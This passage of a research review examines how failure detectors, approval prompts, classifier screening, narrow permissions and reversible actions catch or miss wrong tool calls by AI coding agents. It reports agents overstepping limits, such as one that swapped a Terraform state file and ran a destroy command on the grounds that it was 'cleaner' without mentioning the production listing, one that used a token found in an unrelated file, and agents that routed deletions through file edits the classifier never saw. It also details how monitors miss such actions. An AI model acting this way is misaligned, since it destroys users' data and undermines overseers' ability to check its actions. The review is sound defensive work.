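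The larger drop came when they used the model's own sentences. They had the model answer each TriviaQA question ten times, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers. A probe trained and tested on these sentences was right about 59% of the time, while guessing would have been right about 50% of the time because the two classes were nearly balanced. OPT-6.7B, an older model, gave a similar result.

Servedio and colleagues also kept only questions for which about half of the model's answers were right, because they reasoned that a model can only recognise its mistake if it has some knowledge of the fact. This removed almost all differences in difficulty between questions. A probe that had learned which questions the model finds hard would therefore score close to 50% on this set, even if it did well on TriviaQA as a whole. The fall from 83% to 59% combines the effects of moving to natural sentences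 and removing difficulty as a clue, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The stricter version is closer to what matters for an agent, because the operator wants to know whether a particular call is wrong when the agent sometimes handles the same request correctly. However, both models are old, and other probes, such as Obeso and colleagues' detector of invented names, have done considerably better on text that newer models wrote themselves.

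### Mistakes in the answer key

Before anyone can score a detector, somebody or something has to mark the outputs as right or wrong. Many studies of short factual answers have used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If P is the shared part as a fraction of the model's answer and R is the shared part as a fraction of the reference, the score is

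F = 2PR / (P + R)

and a common rule marks an answer as right when F is at least 0.3. Take the question of who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1968, with "Rod Steiger" as the reference.

| Answer | P | R | F | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod Steiger won | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 | right |
| The Best Actor award at the 1968 ceremony went to Rod Steiger | 2/12 | 1 | 0.29 | wrong |
| Rod Taylor | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | right |

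The rule rejects a correct answer for being long and accepts the wrong actor because he shares a first name with the right one.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) rescored six detectors with labels from GPT-4o mini, which compared the meaning of each answer with the reference. On one set of questions answered by Mistral-7B, the AUROC of a detector based on average token probability fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, and a few detectors scored higher with the new labels.

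The new labels had errors too. Three people checked 200 answers, chosen to include many that GPT-4o mini and ROUGE-L had labeled differently. GPT-4o mini's labels matched the reviewers' judgments far more closely than ROUGE-L's did, but about a quarter of the answers it put in the category being measured did not belong there. Both methods would probably do better on ordinary answers, since this sample included so many disputed ones.

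How such errors affect a detector's score depends on whether they are random. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed that labelling errors unrelated to the detector's scores pull the AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any detector. If A is the true AUROC, a is the share of outputs labelled right that are really wrong, and b is the share labelled wrong that are really right, the measured value is

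0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (A − 0.5)

This is a serious problem when errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 20 are wrong, and a judge correctly labels 97% of the wrong calls and 97% of the right ones. It labels about 19 of the wrong calls as wrong, but also about 29 of the right ones. That makes b about 0.6, while a is close to zero, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to score 0.66. *HALP* (2026), which predicts errors in models that answer questions about images, reports that its GPT-4 judge matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. That agreement is good by the field's standards, but it would be too low for testing a reliable agent.

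Errors shared by the detector and the marking are worse, because they can make a poor detector look good. ROUGE-L marks many long answers as wrong, so a detector that flags long answers, even correct ones, gets a higher score. In *The Illusion of Progress*, repeating each sentence of an answer four times raised a measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 without changing the content.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight detectors under seven ways of marking answers. Detectors that used only the length of an answer did well with most measures of word overlap but came last when a language model did the marking. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length remained competitive even when a language model did the marking. The two studies may disagree partly because they measured length differently. The better results in *The Illusion of Progress* came from the average length of ten sampled answers. In the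 same paper, the length of a single answer came last for Llama but not for Mistral.

A judge from the same family as the detector could introduce a similar bias, since both might make the same mistakes. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B grade its own answers, then rechecked two of the probes using a second judge that could search the web. The second judge was stricter but agreed fairly well with the first, and both probes still outperformed a baseline of question words.

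Labels can be wrong even when the answers are numbers that a program can check. Kirin's first GSM8K test limited the model to 224 tokens. When Kirin repeated the test on 600 other problems with the same limit, 61% of the answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that the program could read counted as correct. Many of the answers marked wrong under the lower limit were unfinished, so a probe trained on those labels would have learned to predict which solutions would be long.

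### Thresholds and false alarms

The best threshold for an alarm can shift when the material changes. Servedio and colleagues also tested the 2023 probe on 245 statements that OPT-6.7B had written. The probe estimates the probability that a statement is true, so the natural threshold is 0.5. At that threshold, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 73% at the best threshold, about 0.89. An operator who had kept the threshold at 0.5 would have let many false statements through. The AUROC of 0.77 can't show this problem because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

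Researchers can avoid inflated results by choosing the threshold on one set of data and testing it unchanged on another. They can also make other choices in advance. Kirin set a minimum of 30 wrong answers for a test to be informative. When a second GSM8K experiment produced only 21, Kirin ran a larger one with 2,000 problems instead of reporting a result based on those 21.

The threshold also determines the number of false alarms, which depends heavily on how often the agent is right. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 calls are wrong, and a detector has a recall of 85% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It gives

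20 × 0.85 = 17 true alarms

980 × 0.10 = 98 false alarms

and misses three errors. Only 15% of its alarms are real. To make at least half of them real with the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.7%.

False alarms also build up over a task. If an agent takes 20 steps, all correct, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

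so the detector would interrupt almost nine out of ten faultless runs. Real steps are unlikely to be independent. If the detector objects to something in the request itself, it may object at every step, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs. The average remains two per run, but the share of runs with an interruption could be as low as 10%. Researchers should therefore measure false alarms per run as well as per call.

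If steps are independent, keeping the share of interrupted runs below 5% requires a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per step. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 1,170 correct steps without a single false alarm, and few experiments are that large.

Current detectors fall far short of this. When the probes of Yeats and colleagues caught 90% of wrong calls, they also stopped about 34% of the correct calls from the largest models. At that rate, only about one in 4,000 faultless 20-step runs would finish without an interruption, again assuming the steps are independent. Sinha did not measure how often the retrained probes raise false alarms on ordinary work with no attacker present, so their higher AUROC does not show how often they would interrupt that work.

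### How the agent will really run

A detector's results apply to the model and settings tested, and a deployed agent may use different ones. Kazei and Sinha both used deterministic decoding, which makes experiments easy to repeat but gives only one run per prompt, so they couldn't compare right and wrong runs of the same request. Kazei also switched off Qwen's written reasoning, which an agent would often use. Turning on the chat template alone made Ruddell's conflict signal disappear.

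An update to the model can matter as much as a change of settings. Kirin repeated the logic test on the earlier version of Ouro from which the main model was trained, using the same 1,164 questions and the same sampling. The main model's probe gave the right answer the higher score in 72% of the pairs. A new probe trained on the earlier version did so in 57%, which could be chance. The two results are not fully comparable, because the earlier version stated a final answer in only 47% of its responses and its right and wrong answers came from different questions. An operator would still have to retest a detector after every update.

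### Which came first

A warning signal is useful only if it comes before the mistake, and an experiment can get this wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Kirin's early GSM8K test cut off each solution where the correct number first appeared, so that the probe couldn't read the answer. If that number never appeared, the text continued to the line with the final answer. But the test also used the correct number to grade the solution, so where the text stopped depended on what the probe was supposed to predict.

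A long lead time is also weak evidence that a detector works unless its false alarm rate is known. A detector that raised an alarm at the first token of every run would warn of every error as early as possible, but it couldn't distinguish runs with errors from runs without them. Sinha's original probe flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the action, but it also flagged all 99 runs in which the agent ignored the planted instruction.

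Some experiments on ordinary failures meet several of these requirements. *Goal-Drift Probes* followed an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B through ALFWorld, a text-based household game, and predicted failed runs three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989. The probes did far better than predictions from the agent's visible behaviour or probes trained on shuffled labels, and they also worked on types of task that were not in the training data. They could have relied on the step number, because a run that is still going after many steps is more likely to fail. After the researchers removed all information about the step number that a linear method can find, the AUROC was still at least 0.939 in every layer.

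That correction might not remove a curved relation with the step number. More importantly for live use, one can identify the point "three steps in advance" only after the run has failed. A live monitor has to score every step without knowing how many are left, and each score is another chance of a false alarm.

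## Safeguards that depend on noticing the error

A detector's score prevents a mistake only if some part of the system acts on it. An operator can stop the model while it is still writing a tool call, run the finished call through a filter, or have a second model or a person review it. Stopping the model mid-call requires a warning before the call is complete. The other checks can block a finished call even if the model gave no warning, but they often miss a wrong call that looks right.

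### Stopping the delete call

Suppose again that an agent has the instruction to delete old test records and names the production database.

| Safeguard | Evidence it uses | When it acts | How the wrong call gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping generation midway | Hidden states, token probabilities or the text so far | Before or after settling, but before emission is complete | Nothing in this evidence looks unusual |
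| Filter | The text of the call | Between emission and execution | The format is valid and no rule covers the name |
| Second model | The request and the call, sometimes also tool results | Between emission and execution | It has the same false information as the first model, or too little |
| Person | An approval prompt, often with the agent's explanation | Between emission and execution | The call resembles many earlier ones that were fine |

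Companies that use a closed model can rarely use hidden states for the first safeguard, because the provider returns only text and sometimes token probabilities. Ruddell acknowledges that his method may need adapting for such models. A provider could run a detector for its customers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's servers already check tool results for planted instructions before its coding agent, Claude Code, reads them. This check looks for attacks rather than mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it uses hidden states.

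A filter with a list of protected names blocks any command that contains `production`, but it blocks one that contains `db-7` only if somebody has added that name to the list. The agent may also put the deletion in a script, and then the filter receives only a line such as `python3 cleanup.py`. If the company sometimes has good reason to delete old customer records, the filter can't block every deletion from the live database.

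A second model can compare the tool call with the request, and a call that names "production" doesn't fit a request about test records. If the databases are named `db-4` and `db-7`, the second model also needs the table that lists their roles. An outdated configuration file that misled the first model would probably mislead the second too.

A person may know which database is live, but that helps only if they look at the call itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. Here the plan to delete old test records is correct, and the error is in which database the call names.

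### How long the window stays open

Ruddell argues that a model without an internal warning leaves no window in which a monitor, a filter or a reviewer could step in. But his experiments measured the time before the model settles, not the time before a tool call runs. In Phi-3-mini's greedy run on the step puzzle, the signal came 57 tokens before settling. At the 30 to 60 tokens a second that he gives for a consumer graphics card, that is

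57 / 60 = 0.95 seconds to 57 / 30 = 1.9 seconds

On data-centre hardware, at 100 to 200 tokens a second, the warning time shrinks to about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. Hardly anyone could review a tool call that quickly, so even with the one model that gave a warning, a human reviewer would need software to hold the call. Ruddell estimates that software could block a pending call in about 50 milliseconds, or consult a small second model in about 500 milliseconds.

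Software can also hold a tool call when the model gives no warning, because the software controls when each finished call runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents that pause before consequential actions and resume only after a person has made an explicit, recorded decision. It cites Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a person can approve a proposed action or take over and change its parameters.

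So even without a warning before the model settles on an output, there may still be time to catch an error before a tool runs. Ruddell's argument is more convincing for a chat reply that appears word by word, because the reader sees the error as soon as the model writes it. It is also somewhat convincing for urgent jobs, such as restarting a failed server, where a long delay is itself harmful.

His deployment advice also assumes a window. For models that can be corrected but give no signal, he recommends external verification of consequential actions. Even in his example of contradictory firewall rules, a program that compared the two commands could find the contradiction, no matter how confident the model was.

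What a silent error does remove is the internal reason to hold this call rather than another. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls a day, of which 5 are wrong, and a person has time to examine 50. Without any signal, the person has to pick calls at random and can expect to come across

50 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.25

wrong calls a day, or one every four days. If a detector places three of the five wrong calls among its 50 most suspicious ones, the person gets to examine three a day. To examine all 1,000 at 20 seconds each would take more than five and a half hours.

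Evidence from outside the model can also flag a suspicious call. Before the deletion runs, the software can count the matching records. If the operator expects about 3,000 old test records and the count is 1.2 million, the software should hold the call, even if the model gave "production" a probability of 100%. The check requires knowing roughly how many records to expect, and it fails if the two databases are about the same size.

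Ruddell's concern is strongest when the reviewer has no such evidence and sees only a well-formed call and perhaps a fluent explanation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes a similar point about approval prompts: the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it.

### A destroy command with a plausible reason

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, while Claude Code was helping him set up another website. He published an account of the incident, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, as alexeyondata. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and uses a state file to track what it manages.

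Grigorev had a new computer and had left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Fortune (2026) traced the later deletion to this setup mistake.

While the agent was deleting duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could use it for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then wrote that it could not finish the job with the command-line tool and would run `terraform destroy` instead. It wrote that this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought this was logical and let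 it proceed.

The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev could not see in his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

| Person or system | Information available before the command ran |
|---|---|
| Grigorev | The command, the agent's reason for it and, apparently, the earlier step that replaced the state file |
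| The agent | The instruction to delete only duplicates, and its own command that replaced the state file |
| Terraform | The list of everything it was about to delete, including the production database |
| Amazon's servers | A valid request to delete the database and its backups |

The agent was right that Terraform had created the duplicates, but it did not mention that the state file now listed the production system as well. Terraform normally shows what it will delete and waits for someone to type "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips the wait. Even a crude check on age could have caught the mistake, because the duplicates were about an hour old and the course data went back two and a half years.

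Nobody measured the model's hidden states, so we can't tell whether the error was silent in Ruddell's sense. The approval failed as a safeguard because Grigorev judged the command by its explanation, even though the decisive evidence was available outside the model.

In the PocketOS deletion two months later, the provider's interface required no confirmation, as the founder complained in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The agent had found the access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token only to add and remove web domains, according to the founder's post in The Daily WTF's *empty pockets*. The warning was in the documentation, which describes the deletion as permanent. A Railway employee pointed this out in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, about a volume that another customer had lost eleven days before the PocketOS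 deletion.

### Screening by a second model

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have by default used a second language model instead of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project folder run without a check. Nearly all other calls go to the second model, which acts as a classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags a call, a second stage reasons about it in writing before deciding. When a call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. Claude Code brings in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

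The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so a persuasive but wrong reason can't influence the decision. In Grigorev's session, such a classifier would have received the instruction to delete only duplicates and the command that unpacked the old folder, but not the reassuring explanation. It might have blocked the destroy command, though nobody has tested this.

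The software also removes tool results, mainly to defend against planted instructions. Anthropic accepts that the classifier then can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up. The same would apply to `db-7` if the table of databases came from a tool. Including the agent's explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions, possibly because the agent's framing influenced it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some outside evidence, such as a current list of unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them.

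OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews any action outside a sandbox, a restricted area in which Codex can work freely. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone.

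In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested Claude Code's classifier on requests with an unclear scope, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". In that example, jobs with almost the same name belonged to other tickets or people. They ran 128 such requests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared the agent's actions with a list of what each request authorised. The table shows how often each system missed an unauthorised action and how often it blocked an acceptable one.

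| System | Unauthorised actions tested | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage alone | 52 from Anthropic's own sessions | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, both stages | The same 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, calls checked in Ji and colleagues' test | 91 on unclear requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex | Synthetic cases | 9.7% | At most about 0.9% |

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. The second stage removed most of them, but it also let more unauthorised actions through. The test included only 52 unauthorised actions, so the true miss rate, measured at 17%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. How those 52 were selected matters even more, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The test therefore excluded errors that nobody noticed, and 17% may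 be too low for errors that look normal.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

Ji and colleagues targeted this kind of ambiguity, and they stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, which come from ordinary work. Of the calls it checked, the classifier blocked 27 of 91 unauthorised ones (30%) and 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%), so across the whole test a block was no evidence that the agent had overstepped. The labels are imperfect. Another Claude model assigned them, and a person who checked 50 agreed with 44.

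Another 93 of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were file edits inside the project. When the usual command for deleting stored files wasn't available, the agent often edited the project file that listed them instead. With these edits included, the system missed 81% of unauthorised actions. It raised the share of requests the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

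The Codex figures have other limits. The miss rate comes from synthetic cases, and Trębacz and colleagues give no rate for real work. They compared the reviewer's approvals with users' approvals, but they also say that users sometimes approve commands without understanding them, so a matching approval doesn't prove that the action was right. The reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox.

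### What people approve

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight as a main way to reduce risk, and that agent products ask users for approval. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary approval prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

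According to the published counts, the testers caught few mistakes that the classifier missed. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so having them review everything it allowed would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose, so an engineer responsible for a live database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting the classifier as a replacement for approval prompts. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a delete call with one wrong word should be harder to spot.

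Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is more informative. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But a model graded the harm, and the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways.

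Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files by agents and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the agent had been set to act without an approval prompt. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed practically anything.

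More prompts can therefore make review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is likely to approve out of habit, so the second safeguard may stop fewer dangerous actions. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with this.

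The content of a permission prompt may matter as much as the number of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Before the delete call, a prompt could also show how many records the call would delete and when they were last changed. The software would have to get this information from the database, not the agent, because an agent that has mistaken production for test could describe 1.2 million customer records as old test data.

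## Safeguards that hold when the error goes unnoticed

Some safeguards work even when nobody suspects that a call is wrong. They limit what the call can reach, keep its effect reversible, or compare its outcome with evidence that didn't come from the model. For example, a password that works only for the test database stops an agent from deleting the production database, even if the agent enters "production" by mistake and neither a second model nor the user detects the error.

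| Design | What happens to the wrong delete call | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | It fails, because the agent may delete only in the test database | Deleting the wrong records in the test database |
| Separate credentials for test and production | The production server rejects the test password | A call with a production password that the agent found elsewhere |
| Fixed rule on the argument | Software rejects any name except `test` | A wrong date, if the rule covers only names |
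| Trial run | Software lists the records the call would delete | A wrong list that looks plausible |
| Delayed or reversible deletion | The records stay recoverable for a set time | An error that nobody notices in that time |
| Isolated environment | The agent deletes records from a copy | The same error, if someone applies the change to the live system |
| Independent check of the result | A monitor notices that customer records have disappeared | Harm done before the check |

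The first three safeguards don't depend on why the model chose the wrong name, so they work equally well whether the cause is a missing fact, a reasoning error or false context. But the person who sets them up can also make a mistake. If an outdated configuration file labels the production server "test", and the operator issues passwords from the same file, the agent's test password will open the production database.

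### Permissions fixed in advance

An agent needs `delete_records` to delete old test records, so a list of permitted tools would have to include it and would not block a call with the wrong argument. The operator has to restrict the argument. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which an operator can narrow permissions: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the arguments, the data that comes back, and the authority the agent can pass on to another agent.

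*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent, however capable, can't misuse a credential that was never issued. That is true as long as the agent can't access a broader credential, such as the token that the PocketOS agent found.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that permissions that are the same for every job can also lack access that one job needs and include sensitive access that it doesn't. Some newer systems therefore set permissions for each task. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Progent applies written policies to tool calls, MiniScope limits an agent's authority to the task, AgenTRIM restricts the tools available at each step, and Conseca generates a policy for each task.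 A correct policy that blocks an attacker from the production database also blocks an agent that tries to access it by mistake. But if a model derives the policy from the request, it may have to guess between `db-4` and `db-7`, just as the agent did.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested a system that plans which tools a task will need before the agent starts. In runs without an attack, the plan covered 91.5% of the tool calls, but it covered every call in only 84.9% of the runs. Allowing only the planned tools blocked 16.2% of the harmless tasks.

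The full version of the system also checks the order and scope of the calls, and it flagged 24 percentage points more of the harmless tasks than the list did. Most of these extra false alarms may come from the ordering rules, which caused 26 of the 35 false alarms on the development tasks, compared with 7 for missing tools and 2 for scope. A scope rule is the kind that would stop a delete call with the wrong database name, so the most useful restriction for that call may also be one that causes few false alarms. However, the system's benefits were measured against attacks, and nobody has counted the honest mistakes it would stop.

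An isolated environment also limits the agent's reach. The agent could delete records from a copy of the database, and software could then compare the copy with the original before anyone changes the live system. This protects whatever is outside the copy, but the agent can still make mistakes inside it. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that work in project folders, recorded a harmful outcome in 64.6% of 9,308 runs. In some tasks, the request was harmless but the agent carried it out unsafely. Benchmarks select difficult situations, so the figure doesn't estimate how often such harm occurs in practice.

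### Extra protection for state-changing steps

Another system called *SABER*, unrelated to the first, also starts from the idea that some steps matter more than others. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether all of an agent's actions contribute equally to failure. They used τ-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and can look up or change bookings and orders.

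They counted the state-changing actions in each run and in a successful reference run for the same task, and took the difference:

d = |actions in this run − actions in the reference run|

They did the same for read-only actions, then used logistic regression to estimate how each difference affects the odds of success. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and one below 1 means each extra mismatch lowers the odds.

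| Model | Airline, state-changing | Airline, read-only | Shop, state-changing | Shop, read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

If GPT-5 has a 75% chance of completing an airline task (odds of 3 to 1), one state-changing action too many or too few multiplies the odds by 0.13, which reduces them to 0.39, or a 28% chance. One mismatch in the read-only actions leaves the chance at about 74%.

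Part of this contrast comes from how τ-Bench scores a run. It mainly compares the final database with the one the reference actions produce, so an extra lookup can't lower the score directly, while an extra refund almost always does. A bad lookup may still cause a failure by leading the agent to issue a wrong refund. The regression would then attribute the failure to the refund, even though the error began with the lookup.

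The measure also counts actions regardless of their arguments. An agent that deletes from "production" instead of "test" still performs one deletion, so d is zero. The regression therefore provides no evidence about the kind of error in the delete call.

SABER's safeguard does cover that error. An auxiliary model decides whether a proposed action would change anything. If so, it restates the call in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. Read-only actions run without confirmation. State-changing actions made up 14% to 18% of the steps, so the user would have to confirm about one step in six. The auxiliary model also reminds the agent of the main rules before a risky step, replaces old parts of the conversation with summaries, and retrieves only the relevant summaries.

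For the delete call, the user would have to confirm deleting old records from the production database. The question appears no matter how confident the agent is, but the user has to notice the mistake. The agent's next action then runs without another check, so if the user rejects "production" and the agent misunderstands the correction, the second wrong call goes through.

Cuadron and colleagues found that errors in τ-Bench itself limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. In 31 of the 50 airline tasks, the instructions lacked a necessary detail, such as which of two credit cards to use. The researchers corrected the tasks and tested SABER on both versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without and with SABER, averaged over three runs.

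| Tasks | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 49.3 → 63.3 | 45.3 → 62.6 | 51.3 → 56.0 |
| Shop | 64.3 → 71.6 | 77.1 → 76.5 | 73.3 → 78.3 |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5 → 78.2 | 78.9 → 82.0 | 72.1 → 80.3 |
| Shop, corrected | 66.9 → 77.7 | 81.4 → 83.0 | 82.3 → 81.0 |

Completion rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, most of all for Qwen3. Three runs of 50 airline tasks give only 150 results, so a small change, such as three points, could easily be chance. Correcting the tasks raised GPT-5's airline score without SABER by 33.6 points, more than SABER added in any comparison.

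The researchers tested the reminders and the confirmation questions separately on Qwen3, keeping the summaries on. On the corrected airline tasks, each raised the score from 58% to about 68%, and together they raised it to 78.7%. On the corrected shop tasks, Qwen3 scored about 81% with either one but 77.7% with both. SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, has no user to ask, so the researchers used only the reminders there, and Qwen3's score rose from 42.6% to 45.1%.

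Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the customer in the τ-Bench tests. It had the task description and didn't tire of questions, whereas real users approve nearly everything, according to Anthropic's figures. Cuadron and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users simplify human feedback. The gains are also in completed tasks, and a task can fail without causing any damage.

### Actions that can be undone

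Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, block a state-changing call unless software can find a way to undo it. A person first lists how each tool's effects could be reversed. Each way back gets a score between 0 and 1, which depends on how sure that person is that it works and how much it would lose, for example through a cancellation fee:

score = confidence × (1 − loss)

With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10%, the score is 0.855. An irreversible effect scores 0. If undoing an action takes several steps, the lowest-scoring step determines the score. POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

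A permanent deletion scores 0 in either database, so POLAR would also stop the agent from deleting the old test records. If the operator adds a way to undo deletions, such as copying the rows first, POLAR allows both calls. The method can limit the damage from a wrong deletion but can't distinguish it from a correct one.

This caution also kept agents from completing some tasks. Kang and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of customer service in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench, and POLAR improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, but the score of GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on shop tasks. The calls that POLAR blocked most often on shop tasks were returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to request.

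Even the airline gains may not come from searching for a way to undo a change. A stricter version accepted only exact reversals, and since the airline tools had none, it blocked nearly every change. It gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080 in the same set of tests. Blocking so many changes probably helped because the right outcome of some airline tasks is to change nothing.

An undo command doesn't always restore everything. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state must have been saved in full, whoever restores it must have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. They tested several recovery methods and found failures that a "can be undone" label would hide.

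In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer changed it afterwards. In all eight tests, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the later work. A method that compared the versions kept the later work when it was in a separate paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. Restoring a production database from that morning's copy to recover deleted rows would likewise erase any bookings made since. Restoring only the deleted rows would usually avoid this.

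Another test used a tool that writes to SQLite, a common database program. The tool makes each change permanent before it returns a result, so the usual rollback command had nothing left to undo. The researchers could recover the old values only because their test had saved them first.

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 agent tools by how far their effects can be reversed. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible and 49 (24%) restorable or reversible at an acceptable cost. The labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI system, he agreed with 75 and judged the effects of 67 other tools harder to undo than their labels indicated.

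In a replay of recorded agent runs, a policy based on these classes would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 runs without an attack, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 (15%) would have finished without asking for approval.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can undo only some of the agent's effects on the outside world. If software restores both to their state before a wrong call, an agent that uses greedy decoding will write the same call again, because its input hasn't changed. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this by keeping a memory of the earlier attempt when it restores the context and the environment together.

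Systems with rollback are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over time, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer described systems that can undo effects on the outside world.

No system can recall information that somebody has already read. Waghmare and Sufi class a leaked file as irreversible, and also any message sent to an outsider, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. A delay helps because it comes before the disclosure. If software holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, anyone who notices a wrong recipient in that time can cancel the email.

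### Trial runs and independent checks

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) divides an agent's failed actions into clean and silent ones. An edit aimed at the wrong part of a file may fail to apply, and the agent can try again. It may also apply without an error message and corrupt the file. The paper proposes lightweight checks before an action that turn silent failures into clean ones.

The software could require the agent to state which kind of database it expects when it makes a delete call, then compare the answer with a label stored in the database itself. If the agent writes "test" and the label is "production", the call fails before it deletes anything. This would catch the error from the stale configuration file, because the label comes from another source. The check would miss an agent that follows an odd instruction and correctly states that it is deleting from production.

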